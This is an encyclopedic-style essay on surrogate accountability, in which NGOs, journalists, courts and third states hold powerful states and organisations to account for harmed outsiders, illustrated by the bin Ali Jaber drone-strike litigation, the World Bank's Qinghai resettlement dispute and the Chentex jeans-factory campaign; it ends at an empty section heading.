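# Surrogate accountability: third parties who hold powerful states to account for affected outsiders

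## Accountability and the people outside a powerful state

In surrogate accountability, a third party holds a powerful actor to account in place of people who cannot do it themselves. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein named the arrangement in 2007. The third party, or surrogate, may be a non-governmental organisation (NGO), a newspaper, a foreign government or a court. The powerful actor is often a state whose decisions harm people abroad. Those people usually have little recourse because they cannot vote in that state, its judges may decline to hear their cases, and their own government may be too weak to bargain for them.

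### The bin Ali Jaber case

In late August 2012 a Yemeni family, the bin Ali Jabers, gathered in the village of Khashamir for a week of wedding celebrations. One of them, an imam named Salem, gave a guest sermon challenging al-Qaeda to justify its attacks on civilians. A few days later three young strangers came looking for him. Salem feared them, so he asked his relative Waleed, one of the two local policemen, to come with him to meet them. Four missiles killed both men and the three strangers.

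This is the family's account, which Judge Brown took as true in *Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber v. United States of America* (2017), as American judges must when they decide whether a suit may go forward. The family alleged that a US drone fired the missiles in a "signature strike", an attack on unidentified people whose pattern of behaviour looks suspicious. They also alleged that Yemeni forces could have stopped the strangers earlier that day, at checkpoints on the roads into the village or from a military base about three kilometres away.

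The family first approached officials in Yemen and then in Washington. The Yemeni government ordered a "condolence" payment worth about $55,000. Later a Yemeni security official offered $100,000 in US dollars and said the money came from the American government, but retracted this when a family member asked for it in writing. The family then sued in the United States for a declaration that the strike was unlawful. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case under the political question doctrine, under which judges do not rule on decisions that the Constitution assigns to Congress or the president. Judge Brown quoted an older Supreme Court ruling that military decisions belong with branches "periodically subject to electoral accountability", but the bin Ali Jabers do not vote in American elections. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in November 2017, as the American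 Society of International Law (ASIL) noted. When relatives of the dead men later filed a complaint in Germany, Reprieve, an NGO that supported them, wrote that the United States had still never formally acknowledged the strike.

Relatives sued the German government in 2014 because signals for American drones over Yemen pass through the US air base at Ramstein, in Germany. They won a partial victory in 2019 but lost it the following year, and the Federal Constitutional Court ended the case in July 2025. According to *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case* (Jones, 2025), the judges accepted that Germany has some duty to protect the basic rights even of foreigners living abroad, but found the link between the strike and German authority too weak for the duty to apply. They also could not establish that the United States had used unjustifiable criteria to tell military targets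 from civilians. Two of the relatives asked, "Where else can we turn for justice?" in a statement published by the Berlin legal organisation supporting them (ECCHR, *No responsibility, no consequences*, 2025).

Other outsiders have since gone to American courts. In January 2026 the families of two Trinidadian men killed by a US missile in a boat in the Caribbean sued for compensation, as CBS News reported in *Families of 2 men killed in Caribbean boat strike sue U.S. government*. One of the two statutes they rely on, the Alien Tort Statute, also figured in the Yemeni suit. In November a group of Ecuadorian fishermen sued over an alleged attack on their vessel, according to ABC News' *Fishermen from Ecuador sue Trump administration over boat strike* (2026). Such people can file suits, but getting an answer from the state that harmed them is harder. Identifying what they lack requires a fairly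 exact definition of accountability.

### What counts as accountability

Much of the later debate starts from the definition that the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane gave in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005). Accountability, in their definition, means that some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. They call the actor being judged the power-wielder and the actor with the right to judge the accountability holder. The three stages of the process require standards, information for the holder about what the power-wielder did, and an available sanction for failure. The process takes place after the fact, though a power-wielder who expects a sanction may behave better beforehand.

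Grant and Keohane add the condition that both sides must generally recognise the standards as legitimate, and must recognise one party's authority to wield power and the other's authority to hold it to account. There is no world legislature to set such standards, so some come from treaties and customary law. Others are informal, above all the human rights norms shared by the elites and publics of the most powerful states. Powerful states therefore have a large influence on the standards by which others might judge them.

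By this definition, the Khashamir case fails on information and sanctions and is shaky on standards. Standards existed in international law on the use of force and in the US executive's own published rules for drone strikes, but the appeals court held that presidents who write such rules do not give judges the power to enforce them. Information was poor because no American official would confirm the strike. There was no sanction, because although money was paid, it was not the result of any finding of wrongdoing.

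Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, stressed that accountability comes in degrees. Those demanding an account may not know what to ask, the power-wielder may not tell them everything, and a sanction may hurt whoever imposes it and still change nothing. In extreme cases the relationship exists only on paper. Keohane noted that Stalin was nominally the agent of the Supreme Soviet, but any member who had demanded an account from him would not have lived long. The article's definition of accountability was also looser than the one Keohane and Grant gave two years later. It required a claimant to assert a right to influence the power-wielder and to have some actual influence, but others could dispute whether the right was valid. The difference matters for surrogates because their right to judge is often disputed. An NGO that shames a government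 into changing course has held it to account under the looser definition, but under the stricter one only if its standing to judge has some general recognition.

Several familiar restraints on power fall outside both versions. Checks and balances work in advance, by making one institution's action depend on another's consent. The US president's veto is such a check, whereas impeachment is a means of accountability because it judges past conduct. Bargaining between states also restrains power without accountability. Governments that bargained over tariffs in the nineteenth century limited what each could get, but they had accepted no prior obligations, so neither could accuse the other of breaching one. People most often confuse accountability with unilateral force, since governments like to describe a bombing or an invasion as "holding someone accountable". Under the old European balance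 of power, states restrained each other by coercion or the threat of it, and Grant and Keohane deny that this was accountability in any meaningful sense.

A rival that coerces a great power, or extracts a trade concession from it, acts for its own reasons and on its own timetable, so the restraint may have no connection with the harm that outsiders suffered. Accountability, by contrast, ties the penalty to a judgment about conduct. Keohane (2006) argued in *Accountability in World Politics* that accountability, where it is feasible, makes restraint regular without the enormous losses that coercion involves, but he conceded that some abuses can be stopped only by legitimate force or material pressure.

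In practice the categories mix. Grant and Keohane's example of a working process is the campaign by poor countries against rich countries' farm subsidies in the Doha Round of trade talks. The subsidies were then seven times as large as all official development aid. Part of the pressure was bargaining, because the poor countries refused to sign without concessions. Accountability also played a part, because the rich countries had spent years criticising one another's agricultural protectionism and found it hard to defend their own.

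### Who may hold power to account

Grant and Keohane find two rival answers to who may judge a power-wielder. Under the participation model, the people affected by its decisions may judge it, and under the delegation model, those who entrusted it with power may. A national election satisfies both, because the voters who grant power are mostly the people subject to it. Across borders, these groups differ. The World Bank received its powers from governments, so under the delegation model it answers to them, notably the US Treasury, while under the participation model it should answer to the poor people whose lives its loans alter. The American judges in the bin Ali Jaber case reasoned along the lines of delegation, while the family's moral claim rested on being affected. But being affected is a hard test to apply worldwide. If it were enough to confer a say, everyone who buys petrol could demand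 a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and there is no global public with agreed boundaries that could settle who belongs.

In the absence of such a public, Grant and Keohane looked for mechanisms that already operate in world politics, and found seven.

| Mechanism | Who judges | Who answers | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | Subordinate officials | Lost career opportunities |
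| Supervisory | States | Multilateral organisations and their heads | Limits on action, loss of office |
| Fiscal | Funding agencies | The bodies they fund | Budget cuts |
| Legal | Courts | Officials or agencies | From reduced authority to criminal penalties |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Firms or governments | Costlier capital, or none |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Organisations and their leaders | Weaker ties, less support from others |
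| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Individuals or agencies | Lost prestige and self-esteem |

The first four rely on delegation and the last three on participation. Each gives power to a different group, and these groups, such as bondholders, judges and newspaper readers, want different things.

### Powerful democracies abroad

Most of the mechanisms in the table constrain a great power weakly or not at all. It has no hierarchical superior and does not depend on other governments for funding. It supervises multilateral organisations and seldom submits to them, with the World Trade Organization as the main exception. International courts have little power over it, and the United States in particular has resisted them. Grant and Keohane argue that such states do not depend on markets either. Keohane later allowed that financial markets can discipline democratic governments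 by raising their borrowing costs, but this does very little for a family like the bin Ali Jabers, because lenders look at whether a government will repay. That leaves peer pressure and reputational damage, which Grant and Keohane think are the only forms of external accountability that very powerful democracies face consistently across a range of issues.

Protesters and critics of globalisation direct their complaints about accountability mainly at bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The two authors find this ironic, because states supervise these organisations closely and control their budgets, while the powerful states behind them answer to far fewer people outside their own borders.

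A constitutional democracy answers at home to voters, legislators, courts and organised interests. This may sometimes protect foreigners too, but Grant and Keohane warn that the mechanisms which make a government responsive to its citizens can work against noncitizens. An elected leader who gives voters what they want may do so at the expense of people who cannot vote. Drone strikes are an example. In a separate opinion in the Yemeni case, Brown cited a 2015 Pew Research Center survey in which 58 per cent of Americans approved of the strikes and 35 per cent disapproved. While 48 per cent were very concerned that the strikes endangered innocent civilians, only 29 per cent were very concerned about whether they were legal. A president would find little electoral reason in these figures to stop the strikes.

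Brown had further doubts about the remedy her own court had pointed the family to. She found "pitifully little oversight within the Executive" and called congressional oversight a joke. If she was right, accountability here was weak even towards Americans, who can vote.

Grant and Keohane use the United States' invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example of how peer and reputational pressure can fail. In the months before the war, France, Germany and Russia tried what they call "soft balancing". The three states sought to constrain the United States without threatening force, by denying that an attack would be legitimate. The attempt failed for three reasons. Governments had no firm consensus on what conduct would be legitimate, so they had no agreed standard to hold the United States to. The United States had enough material resources, including military force, to do without its critics' help.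 And its leaders had strong legitimacy at home, so foreign criticism did not turn the American public against them. Grant and Keohane concluded that a state with these advantages may be largely immune from sanctions, as the United States was that year.

Keohane was slightly more hopeful in 2006. He thought extremely powerful states "virtually immune from accountability if they refuse to accept it", but he also thought that foreign criticism could affect a democracy through its domestic politics. Such criticism gives arguments and moral support to the government's domestic opponents, and it worries people who care less about the victims than about their country's standing. His example was the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and Guantanamo. He judged that the American public's reaction was muted and that the stronger reaction abroad kept the issue alive inside the United States. This is a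 plausible reading of one episode, but he does not test it against others. If it is correct, outsiders' best way to hold a powerful democracy to account may be through some of its own citizens.

Outsiders can rarely open that route alone. As Grant and Keohane put it, "Those who would hold power-wielders to account need power themselves", and people like the bin Ali Jabers have almost none, so somebody else has to supply it. After a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, Amnesty International investigators used satellite imagery, video and interviews to conclude, in *USA/Iran*, that the United States was responsible for the deaths of 168 people, more than 100 of them children, and had violated the laws of war. In November, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined American accountability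 under the same body of law. Amnesty could supply standards and information, but for sanctions it had to call on authorities with the power to prosecute. It also looked to the United States' own investigation to explain the targeting, including any part that artificial intelligence (AI) had played in it.

Nobody in Minab elected Amnesty, and an organisation that picks its own cases may pick those that matter most to its donors or staff, so it is unclear whose interests such stand-ins serve. They may also have too little power. Peer and reputational pressure work on a state that needs other countries' cooperation or good opinion. A state with a decisive lead in AI, rich and well armed enough that no coalition could soon match it, might need much less of either, and it is an open question which stand-ins could still influence it.

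## What surrogate accountability is

Rubenstein (2007), in *Accountability in an Unequal World*, argued that people need surrogate accountability while power-wielders are much stronger than accountability holders. She also argued that it is usually worse than ordinary accountability.

### The case for a second-best

Rubenstein begins with what she calls the standard model, in which holding an actor accountable means sanctioning it if it fails in its obligations without a justification or excuse. She argues that less powerful actors cannot hold more powerful ones accountable in this way because they cannot sanction them. Since inequality is unlikely to disappear soon, she concludes that people need "second-best" forms of accountability in the meantime. These must be feasible under inequality and provide as many of the benefits of standard accountability as possible.

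The legal scholar Swaril Dania elaborates on the second premise in *Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space* (2021), writing that poverty, illness, illiteracy and political exclusion can leave people unable to use a right they formally have. A worker exploited in a multinational's factory may be entitled to complain, but she keeps quiet because she is desperately poor and easy to replace. Fair elections, independent courts and a free press would in time enable her to seek accountability herself. Dania thinks these are the better remedies, but too slow for someone who needs help now.

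Weakness at the sanction stage also undermines the other two stages. A power-wielder usually has the best information about its own conduct and little wish to share anything that could get it punished. In the standard model, the threat of a sanction gives it a reason to talk, because it has to persuade the holders that it complied. Rubenstein observes, in a passage that Dania quotes, that this incentive grows with the holders' part in sanctioning. If they have no part in it, the power-wielder can ignore their questions. It can also dictate the standards, since people who cannot punish it have little to bargain with. The American officials who would not confirm the strike on Khashamir had nothing to fear from the bin Ali Jabers.

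### Can the weak do nothing?

The claim that the weak cannot sanction the strong has good evidence behind it, but it is too sweeping if taken literally. *Accountability as Resistance*, by the political theorist Suzanne Dovi, quotes the philosopher Leif Wenar on development aid. Wenar judged that any group of poor people has "virtually zero" power to penalise any group of rich people for giving too little aid, or aid that does not work. Even Save the Children UK, a leader in involving poor people in its projects, did not let them penalise its staff or redirect money against the staff's wishes.

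Garment workers have done somewhat better. The Clean Clothes Campaign, which defends workers' rights in the clothing industry, has a complaints procedure that workers themselves start (Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald, 2016, *Does it matter if beneficiaries participate in transnational non-state regulation?*). Together with local unions and NGOs, the workers ask the campaign for help and supply information about the alleged violations. The poor countries that refused to sign a trade deal in the Doha Round are another exception, since they penalized much richer ones.

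In both examples, the stronger party needed something from the weaker one. A factory can run without any one worker but not without all of them, and the trade round could not conclude without the poor countries' signatures. The United States needed nothing like that from the villagers of Khashamir. The premise is therefore close to true for people whom a foreign state harms from the air, but less so for people whose labour, land or consent the power-wielder wants.

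Rubenstein's conclusion does not need the sweeping version of the premise. A surrogate is useful wherever the holders' own sanctions are too small, or too harmful to the holders themselves, to change the power-wielder's conduct. But with the weaker premise, standard and surrogate accountability differ only by degree. In the standard model, as Dania reproduces it, the holders need only "help to" sanction the power-wielder. Garment workers who start a complaint and leave the pressure to activists and consumers have arguably helped to do so.

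One could also dispute the first premise, that accountability needs sanctions. Koenig-Archibugi (2010), in *Accountability in transnational relations*, quotes a definition by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens that puts more weight on explanation. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question and judge it, and the actor "may face consequences". Dovi opens her paper with an example of an explanation without sanctions. After leaving office, Bill Clinton apologised before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee for championing policies that had destroyed Haiti's rice production, including lower tariffs on US rice. Haitians thus got an admission of fault without sanctioning anybody. But Clinton chose when to apologise and spoke to American senators, and no Haitian could have made him do it. This supports Rubenstein's premise, at least where the power-wielder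 would rather say nothing.

### A surrogate at each stage

Rubenstein describes three variants of the surrogate model, each based on the usual sequence of standards, information and sanction. In each variant, a surrogate takes over one stage and the accountability holders keep the other two, though in practice surrogates may take over more.

A surrogate at the standards stage gets a rule adopted that the holders could not have won by themselves. In 2010 the US Congress required companies to show that the minerals in their products did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or, if they did, had not contributed to the conflict there. Two NGOs, ENOUGH in the United States and Global Witness in Britain, led the campaign for this rule. Rubenstein opens a later article, *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), with this case and argues that it is beside the point that nobody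 elected such organisations. Congolese miners and villagers had no vote in Congress either, so only someone else could press their interest in a rule about American supply chains, though they may not have wanted this particular rule.

Journalists and campaigners are the typical surrogates for information. Dania retells a case from the political theorists Terry Macdonald and Kate Macdonald, in which campaigners gathered evidence of conditions in Nicaraguan garment factories that supplied Northern companies. In 1997 the American television programme *Hard Copy* broadcast the evidence, and several large companies, including Nike and Reebok, admitted responsibility. The campaigners and the broadcaster brought what the workers already knew to consumers, who could respond by refusing to buy.

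Rubenstein's example of a sanction is a donor cutting off an aid organisation that fails to meet accepted standards. The recipients suffer from bad aid but have no money to withhold, so the donor acts in their place. The donor is also an accountability holder itself, because it wants to know what became of its money. A single cut in funding can therefore belong to both kinds of accountability, and it may be hard to tell for whose sake the donor made it. A donor interested mainly in tidy accounts might punish an agency that fed people well but kept poor records. Dania notes that a power-wielder will put up with a very mild sanction and carry on as before, while a very severe one will stop it from taking any risks. If the donor misjudged the severity either way, the aid recipients would bear the consequences rather than the donor.

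Several surrogates can divide the work. A discussion paper for the World Refugee Council proposed a body that would use information from United Nations agencies and independent experts to review, every four years, how far each state shares responsibility for refugees. Dania reads this as surrogate accountability for refugees in which NGOs also take part.

The power-wielders in most of these examples are companies and aid organisations, which need customers or funds. Surrogates can set standards for a great power and gather information about it in much the same way. The model is hardest to apply to states at the sanction stage, because a great power does not depend on donors for money.

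### Why the substitute is usually inferior

The main defect of surrogate accountability is that the people a surrogate acts for cannot sanction it. Voters can punish a parliament that fails to control ministers, so ministers answer to voters through a chain of two links. Koenig-Archibugi stresses that surrogates are not links in such chains. If an NGO picks the wrong case or settles for too little, the people it acted for cannot punish it and often have no way to tell it to stop.

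Surrogacy also changes whom the power-wielder has to convince. The power-wielder must explain itself to the holders when they impose the sanction, but when a surrogate imposes it, the power-wielder has reason to satisfy the surrogate, and the holders may learn nothing. Fear of the surrogate can even reduce the flow of information. Dovi points out that aid organisations afraid of losing funds or facing lawsuits have an incentive not to criticise or correct their own work.

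Most surrogates also act without authority delegated by anyone. Dania calls their status "self-asserted" and warns that an organisation far removed from the people it claims to serve may be captured by elites with their own agenda. Those people can sometimes push back. Andrews (2014), in *Downward Accountability in Unequal Alliances*, compared NGOs' responses to demands from the Zapatistas, an indigenous rebel movement in southern Mexico, to find out when NGOs answer to the communities they support. Communities with an organised movement behind them are better placed to make such demands than a family that has lost two relatives in a remote village.

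Rubenstein calls surrogate accountability "usually" inferior to the standard kind, but she also holds that it has some benefits the standard kind lacks. One plausible benefit is safety, because people who would face reprisals for complaining can stay anonymous by letting an organisation abroad complain for them. Another is expertise, since a specialised NGO may know what a workable labour standard looks like, or how to read a resettlement plan, when the people affected do not. Both benefits depend on the surrogate using its freedom well.

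Voters may dismiss an official for a foolish reason and the dismissal still counts as accountability, because the decision was theirs to make. A surrogate can't defend a foolish punishment this way, so surrogates need criteria of their own. Rubenstein therefore asks how close the surrogate came to gathering the information and imposing the sanctions that the accountability holders would have. Dania applies the same question to standards and adds a longer-term test, whether the surrogate strengthens the holders and the institutions through which they could one day act for themselves.

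The first of these tests, whether the surrogate tracks the holders' interests and wishes, is hard to apply because it requires judging what people would have done with power and information they never had. The holders' interests may also differ from their wishes. A family may want a public admission that a strike took place, while its lawyer sees a better chance of winning money.

### Neighbouring ideas

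Several other concepts describe third parties who restrain the powerful. Hirschmann (2018) developed the broadest, "pluralist accountability", in *Guarding the guards* to explain how courts, NGOs and regional bodies hold international organisations to account for human rights violations. One of her examples is the lawsuit two NGOs brought in New York in 2013 over the cholera epidemic in Haiti, which they claimed UN peacekeepers had spread. In her account, the third party is outside the relationship between the body that gives a mandate and the one that carries it out. Pluralist accountability is complete when third parties set standards, monitor compliance and impose sanctions, though different third parties may perform different functions. It is incomplete when they perform only one or two of the three.

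Hirschmann avoids the word "surrogate" because she thinks it implies that affected people are directly involved, which is not always so in the cases she studies. This is a slightly odd reading of Rubenstein, whose surrogates step in where affected people cannot act. The concepts still differ, because a surrogate acts on behalf of particular people who have a claim to an account, while Hirschmann's third parties need not act on anyone's behalf. She argues that competition for status and resources helps draw them in. A court that reviews UN sanctions to protect its own legal order would fit her concept but not necessarily Rubenstein's.

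"Proxy accountability" is much closer to surrogate accountability. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2012), in *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance*, use the term for arrangements in which consumers and activists hold the managers of private labour-standards schemes accountable "on behalf" of workers in poorer countries. They contrast this with accountability to the workers themselves. Proxy accountability is in effect surrogate accountability within one kind of institution. The term arose for comparing these schemes, some of which adopt measures that the workers do not seem to welcome.

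In the "boomerang" pattern, which the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), groups whose own government will not listen turn to allies abroad, who get other governments or international organisations to press that government from outside. The allies are surrogates if the pressure carries a judgment about past conduct, but not if they are only lobbying for a new policy. Unlike the boomerang, which starts with a request from local groups, surrogate accountability can begin without one, as when a journalist uncovers a massacre before any survivor has spoken.

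Surrogacy also differs from representation, though people often confuse the two. A representative speaks or decides for others, perhaps in negotiations where nobody has done anything wrong. A surrogate helps to judge and sanction a power-wielder, and can do so without claiming to speak for the victims. For example, a newspaper that publishes satellite images of a bombed school takes over part of the information stage without representing anyone.

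A rival that weakens a power-wielder for its own advantage is the furthest from surrogate accountability. Its pressure, like the coercion that Grant and Keohane excluded from accountability, involves no judgment of what happened to the outsiders, even if they end up better off.

Surrogate accountability requires a power-wielder that owes some people an account of its conduct towards them, and a third party that does at least part of the judging and sanctioning of that conduct. The label fits less well if those people reject what the third party does, or if they can punish the third party for doing badly.

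### Hard cases

Rubenstein illustrates the first of these complications with an example that Dovi discusses at length. Some female refugees in West Africa had sex with aid workers in exchange for food or other help. One of them told investigators that if she named the man he would be fired, "and then how will I feed my child and myself?" Rubenstein argues that if the NGO fires him, it is hard to call this accountability to the woman, because she rejects the standard the NGO is applying.

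She may not reject the standard. Her words are about the consequences of the penalty, and she might well condemn the man's conduct if she had another way to feed her child. If so, the NGO has the right standard but the wrong sanction, or has applied the sanction before giving her another source of food. Either way, she would not have chosen the dismissal, so it fails as surrogate accountability to her. It may still succeed as surrogate accountability to others. Rubenstein notes that only some of the women did not want the NGOs to hold these men accountable, and those who did have a claim too. An NGO may also have good reasons to dismiss him that are unrelated to surrogacy, since it employs him and has to protect other refugees. Dovi concludes that institutions should have incentives to offer better choices to people in the woman's position.

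In another of Rubenstein's examples, NGOs sanction the World Bank for failing to protect or compensate Chinese peasants affected by its projects, but the peasants cannot sanction the NGOs. A 1999 dispute shows why it matters which peasants are meant. The Bank had agreed to help finance a poverty programme in western China. Part of it would move 57,775 poor farmers from eroded hillsides in Qinghai province to a county some 300 miles further west, in a Mongol and Tibetan autonomous prefecture. About 4,000 people already lived in the area.

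The International Campaign for Tibet, an NGO based in Washington, complained on behalf of local residents to the Inspection Panel, an independent body that examines whether the Bank has followed its own policies. The complaint, which the Panel reproduces in its *Report and Recommendation on Request for Inspection*, alleged that the newcomers would overburden the land and inflame ethnic tensions. It also alleged that the Bank had released its environmental analysis only days before the vote on the loan, nearly six months later than its rules required. The Bank's managers defended most of their decisions but admitted "a shortcoming in the timeliness" of disclosure.

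All three stages are visible here. The standards were the Bank's own policies, so it could hardly refuse to recognise them. Some of the information came from inside the region, including two letters smuggled out of China, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Poverty project endangers Tibetans* (1999). The NGO had no sanction of its own because the Bank's executive directors controlled the money, so it put pressure on people who could influence them. The NGO's supporters lobbied the US government while specialists in Washington drafted the complaint, according to New Tactics, a website for human rights campaigners. Protesters camped outside the Bank's headquarters and the Dalai Lama spoke in the city in the week before a board meeting, as the Bretton Woods Project's *China project shakes Bank* (2000) recounts.

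The directors approved the loan in June 1999 but withheld the $40 million for Qinghai until the Panel finished its review. In September they authorised a full investigation. The Bank eventually withdrew from the resettlement. The magazine Multinational Monitor, a critic of the Bank, attributed the withdrawal to pressure from NGOs around the world.

This counts as surrogate accountability, with the residents as the holders. Several of them had signed letters appointing the NGO as their agent. The Panel asked for proof of this kind, and its rules allowed a foreign representative only in exceptional cases, when nobody suitable was available locally. The signatories could presumably have withdrawn their letters, a power that Rubenstein's peasants lack. In practice, however, they had to keep their names secret and so could not supervise the NGO's office in Washington.

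The NGO was not a surrogate for the 57,775 farmers. They were also poor Chinese peasants, and the campaign worked against the part of the project that the Bank had designed for their benefit. The NGO also had its own cause, self-determination for Tibetans, which it had promoted since 1988. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby later used the episode to ask whom such NGOs represent, and a former chairman of the Panel accused him of bias and careless research in a letter to the editor of *Foreign Policy*. Wade (2009) called his study of the same dispute *Accountability gone wrong*. The NGO did represent the residents who signed, but it decided for itself which side to take among the other people the project affected.

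States are harder to classify than NGOs because they have their own people to answer to. A home state is the affected outsiders' own state, and a third state is neither their state nor the power-wielder. When a home state demands an explanation or compensation for its citizens, and they can vote it out, it is their agent. They gave it the task and can punish it for failing, so this is standard accountability through a chain, and strictly speaking the home state is not a surrogate. Dania notes that international law has traditionally relied on states in this role, and that inequality between states now often prevents them from performing it well.

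The answer changes if the citizens cannot punish their government. A dictatorship that takes up the case of one of its own bombed villages resembles a foreign NGO in that the villagers have no control over it. Sometimes the home state is also partly responsible for the problem. In the Qinghai case, the Chinese government was the World Bank's borrower, so the residents could not expect it to complain to the Bank for them. The answer therefore depends on whether the outsiders have any control over the government that acts for them, which sharing its nationality does not guarantee.

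A third state has no such tie, so it can be a surrogate in the full sense if it acts on the outsiders' behalf. Koenig-Archibugi warns that it is usually difficult to tell whether an actor is doing this or simply promoting its own interests and values. He concludes that Rubenstein's distinction matters in theory but is awkward to use in describing real politics. Motives are a poor test anyway. Governments have several at once, as do NGOs that need publicity and donations, so requiring pure motives would rule out almost all surrogates.

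A better test is whether the sanction depends on how the power-wielder treats the affected outsiders. Suppose a power-wielder strikes a foreign village, and a third state stops selling it drone parts but promises to resume sales once it has investigated the strike and compensated the families. If the families want roughly what the third state demands, this counts as surrogate accountability, even if the ban also pleases the third state's voters or arms industry, because the penalty follows from a judgment about the strike and ends when the power-wielder makes amends. A tariff that the third state had long planned does not count, even if it happens to make the next strike more expensive and the villagers find it useful.

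Many real sanctions fall between these two, and often one can classify them only by how they end. If the third state lifts its ban when the power-wielder offers it a favourable trade deal but offers the families nothing, it was probably bargaining for itself.

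## NGOs and journalists as surrogates

Like the Tibet campaigners in the Qinghai dispute, NGOs and journalists can usually supply standards and information but rarely have a sanction of their own. Macdonald and Macdonald, in *NGOs as Agents of Global Justice*, observe that NGOs resist domination mostly with ad hoc tools, which seldom let them impose rules on others systematically. To punish a power-wielder, they have to recruit others who can, such as consumers, investors, legislators, courts or suppliers.

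One of the two theorists' examples comes from Ghana, where a group of NGOs that were worried about the social effects of a new International Monetary Fund loan held public forums to collect citizens' requests. They and their international allies then pressed the Fund's executive directors from six powerful countries, including the United States and China, to support those requests. The final programme included several of the requested measures, among them safeguards for spending on the poor. These NGOs were trying to shape a future decision, but campaigners who want to punish past conduct use similar methods.

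When NGOs and journalists rely on others to impose sanctions, those others have their own interests. A shop may drop a factory with bad conditions when campaigners wanted it to demand improvements there, and a legislator may lose interest after the next election. So even after an abuse is exposed, nobody may punish it, the power-wielder may carry on despite being punished, or it may reform but give nothing to the people it has already harmed.

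### The Chentex jeans factory

Macdonald and Macdonald's 2006 article on accountability in the garment industry drew on the Nicaraguan factory campaigns whose evidence *Hard Copy* broadcast in 1997. In 2000 a new dispute began at Chentex, a factory in Managua owned by the Taiwanese company Nien Hsing. According to *Der Fall Chentex*, an account by the German solidarity group Öku-Büro, about 1,900 people there sewed some 20,000 pairs of trousers a day for the American market.

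In March 2000 Nien Hsing raised wages at all its Nicaraguan factories except Chentex, which had been unionised since 1998. Management then dismissed eight of the most active union members, and almost all the workers went on strike for four days in May. The labour ministry ruled the dismissals legal. Over the following months the company dismissed about 700 workers, most of them union members or sympathisers.

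The workers had used their own sanction, the strike, and lost. Their home state did not help them either. CorpWatch's *TAIWAN* reported that Taiwan was investing heavily in Nicaragua and had given $14 million to build the country's presidential palace and foreign ministry.

The National Labor Committee (NLC), a campaign group in New York, took up the case. Much of its information came from the workers, who said they earned $60 a month, or about 20 cents for each $30 pair of jeans. In July the NLC took a delegation that included a Democratic congressman to Managua, and the Nicaraguan government later refused to let the NLC's director back into the country. Nicaraguan unionists toured the United States, and activists handed out leaflets outside shops in more than 100 cities.

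The campaigners tried to impose sanctions in several ways at once. They asked shoppers to write to the retailers but not to boycott the jeans, because a boycott could cost the workers their jobs. Kohl's, the department store chain that bought the most from Chentex, replied that it did not interfere in its suppliers' labour disputes. In Taiwan, a solidarity committee disrupted Nien Hsing's shareholders' meeting. Öku-Büro credits the protests with more than halving the company's share price, but this is doubtful because the Taiwanese stock market as a whole lost over 40 per cent in 2000.

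Legislators had more leverage. Sixty-eight Democrats in Congress signed a letter asking President Clinton to have the US embassy investigate. They could point out that the American armed forces were selling Chentex jeans in shops on their bases. The US government then warned Nicaragua to enforce its labour laws or lose trade preferences. This threatened Nicaragua rather than Chentex, but Nicaragua had the power to act against the company.

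The unionists also went to court in both countries. A Nicaraguan appeals court ruled in April 2001 that Chentex had dismissed nine union leaders illegally and ordered it to take them back, according to Socialist Worker. CorpWatch attributes a similar order to the country's highest court, in May. Four of the dismissed leaders had also sued in the United States under the Alien Tort Statute, which the bin Ali Jabers later relied on. Nien Hsing settled in May 2001. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented the four, attributes that decision to bad publicity and the risk of heavy damages in its case summary, *Manzanarez v. C&Y Sportswear, Nien Hsing Textile Co., Ltd. and Chentex Garments*. The day after the settlement, the American judge dismissed the suit and held that international law recognised no labour rights.

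The surviving accounts differ on what the workers got. The Center for Constitutional Rights says that the company reinstated all of them. Marks (2001), in *Nicaraguan workers globalise solidarity*, reports in more detail that 21 dismissed unionists returned with back pay, while seven union leaders received double severance pay instead of returning. His version is more believable, because a tentative deal in January had also left out most of the leaders. The Associated Press reported in CNN's *Nicaraguan workers protest 'bad publicity' in U.S. labor case* (2001) that this deal covered at least 80 other dismissed workers. Even by that count, there is no record that most of the 700 got anything. The company had negotiated pay rises with a rival union friendlier to management.

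It is also unclear which sanction worked. CorpWatch says Nien Hsing lost American orders. Öku-Büro reports that no buyer cancelled, and that some bought less because jeans were selling badly. Marks attributes the agreement to the Nicaraguan court order, which fits the timing best. The American trade warning may still have made the authorities more willing to stand up to a large investor.

In January 2001 some garment workers in Managua demonstrated against the campaign because they feared that the factory would close. Chentex paid for the buses that took them to the American embassy, so the demonstration is weak evidence of what workers wanted. But Sandra Ramos, who led an organisation of women factory workers, also feared for 2,000 jobs at three factories. She thought the union's demands were just but its methods wrong. The NLC itself had warned internally in September that Kohl's and Target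 seemed to be cutting their orders, which it did not want. Campaigners can turn buyers against a factory, but they cannot control whether the buyers respond by cutting orders.

The change in Nien Hsing's conduct did not last. The settlement required the campaigners to end their campaign, and the independent union later disappeared from the factory, according to Coolloud's *Independent Union Re-established in Nien Hsing Nicaraguan Plant* (2007). When workers at another Nien Hsing factory founded a union in December 2006, management again dismissed about 50 people. This time it signed an agreement within weeks, just before foreign NGOs were due to start a campaign. The union believed the company wanted to avoid another big fight. Rulings by the labour ministry probably also helped, and a left-wing government had just come to power.

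Other Central American campaigns ended in similar ways. The sociologist Ralph Armbruster-Sandoval studied four of them, in Guatemala, Honduras, El Salvador and Nicaragua. In three, the workers won better pay and conditions, according to Schlotter's summary of the findings in *Chicano Studies Professor to Discuss and Sign New Book* (2005). Two of the factories with union contracts later closed, and the third stayed open but cut the number of unionised workers. Armbruster-Sandoval blamed both quarrels among the campaigners and the companies' ability to withstand embarrassment or move elsewhere.

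### Civilian deaths in American air strikes

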